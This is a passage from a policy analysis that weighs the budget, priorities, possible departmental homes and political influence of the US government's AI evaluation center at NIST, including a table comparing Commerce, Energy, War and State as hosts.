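At the present budget, this money would have to come from tests for hacking or biological weapons, and few people in Washington would support that trade. Setting the money aside would be much easier with a budget of $100 million. Congress would also have to name the subjects in the law. Otherwise a commerce secretary who disliked research on discrimination could spend the reserved money on measuring productivity.

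NIST could do some of this work outside the center. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses nonpublic data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The science committee also approved measures for NIST to study the origin of digital content, help document AI models and track their flaws on the same day it approved the bill on the center, according to Roll Call.

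This is politically safer, because the work would not compete with weapons tests for the same money. But other parts of NIST lack the center's agreements with developers, so they would probably see most models only after release. That delay is acceptable for studying the origin of images but worse for discrimination, which is easier to correct before many employers have built a model into their hiring software. The Congressional Research Service noted that one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. The bill would place the burden on developers and deployers and would not depend on the center's priorities.

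### Where the center could go

Transformer reported that some lawmakers have considered moving the center out of the Commerce Department because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, so it may be reluctant to act on bad news about American companies. The Energy Department has security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The State Department has expertise in diplomacy, and the War Department in military uses.

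The science committee's bill would do little to advance this idea. It would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study a move, and the study would cover only other places within Commerce. The table compares the options based on how these departments have behaved so far.

| Home | Expertise gained | Independence lost | Developers | Foreign partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | None new; keeps its measurement specialists | None, but remains exposed to the commerce secretary | Familiar, with no power to regulate | Trusted on technical standards |
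| Elsewhere in Commerce | Export controls, if placed with the officials who enforce them | Some, since it would be closer to political decisions | More guarded if its findings could lead to a ban | Might see it as a tool of trade policy |
| Energy | Nuclear and biological knowledge, supercomputers, cleared staff | Considerable, because of the weapons laboratories' secrecy | Already work with the department | Close allies comfortable, others less so |
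| War | Military hacking and real operational needs | Most | Interested in contracts, but wary after the dispute with Anthropic | Least likely to accept its findings |
| State | Diplomacy and contacts with other governments | Moderate, since foreign policy could affect its conclusions | Little reason to share technical details | Easy to contact, but findings might look diplomatic |

The Department of Energy has the best technical case for housing the center, because of its nuclear specialists and its computers. But it has told the public very little about its tests of Anthropic's models, and a center inside the department would probably adopt similar habits. The department could lend the center cleared specialists and computer time instead of taking it over.

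The most plausible move would be to make the center a separate agency inside Commerce. Its head would outrank the center's present director and might be included in more meetings. But the center would lose some of the protection that NIST's reputation for neutrality provides, and it would have to build its own legal and administrative staff on a very small budget. If it were placed with the export control officials, a company would have to consider that a voluntary test might support an order against it months later.

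NIST is the best home for the center for now, mainly because the center's problems in 2026 came from the White House and the commerce secretary. Moving it to another department would only change which secretary could silence it. A legal right to publish and a place in White House meetings would help more, wherever the center was.

### Could it have influence without security sponsors?

Defenders of the current arrangement could object that these changes would leave the center principled but without influence, because presidents pay attention to the NSA and can easily ignore a civilian office of technical experts.

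The center does need the security agencies' knowledge, and none of these proposals would take it away. The science committee's bill even requires the center to consult them. But the agencies' support has not brought the center much influence. The center led TRAINS and still had little say in the decision on Fable. The British institute has had more influence, but its access to the prime minister and its published results may explain that just as well as its intelligence links do.

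Publishing a finding can give an evaluation body influence, because a minister who ignores a public finding has to explain why. A private finding from the NSA may change a decision faster, but a weak office that gives its findings only to stronger agencies depends on those agencies to pass them on.

Industry could also take over some of the center's role if the center publishes little. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the Director of National Intelligence may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. Such a body would know the technology well and probably have far more money than the center. But it would also have an incentive to set undemanding standards, and the public would need independent test results to tell whether they were good enough.

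A legal seat in White House meetings would not guarantee that anyone took the center's advice. NIST had a strong statute behind its cryptography work and still deferred to the NSA. However, Transformer mentioned a report that the center would play a "crucial" role in the administration's voluntary model standards, so officials seem to want its expertise even when they do not want its publications. The center's leaders could therefore bargain, offering the NSA faster tests and better specialists in language models in return for cleared staff and a public summary of the results.
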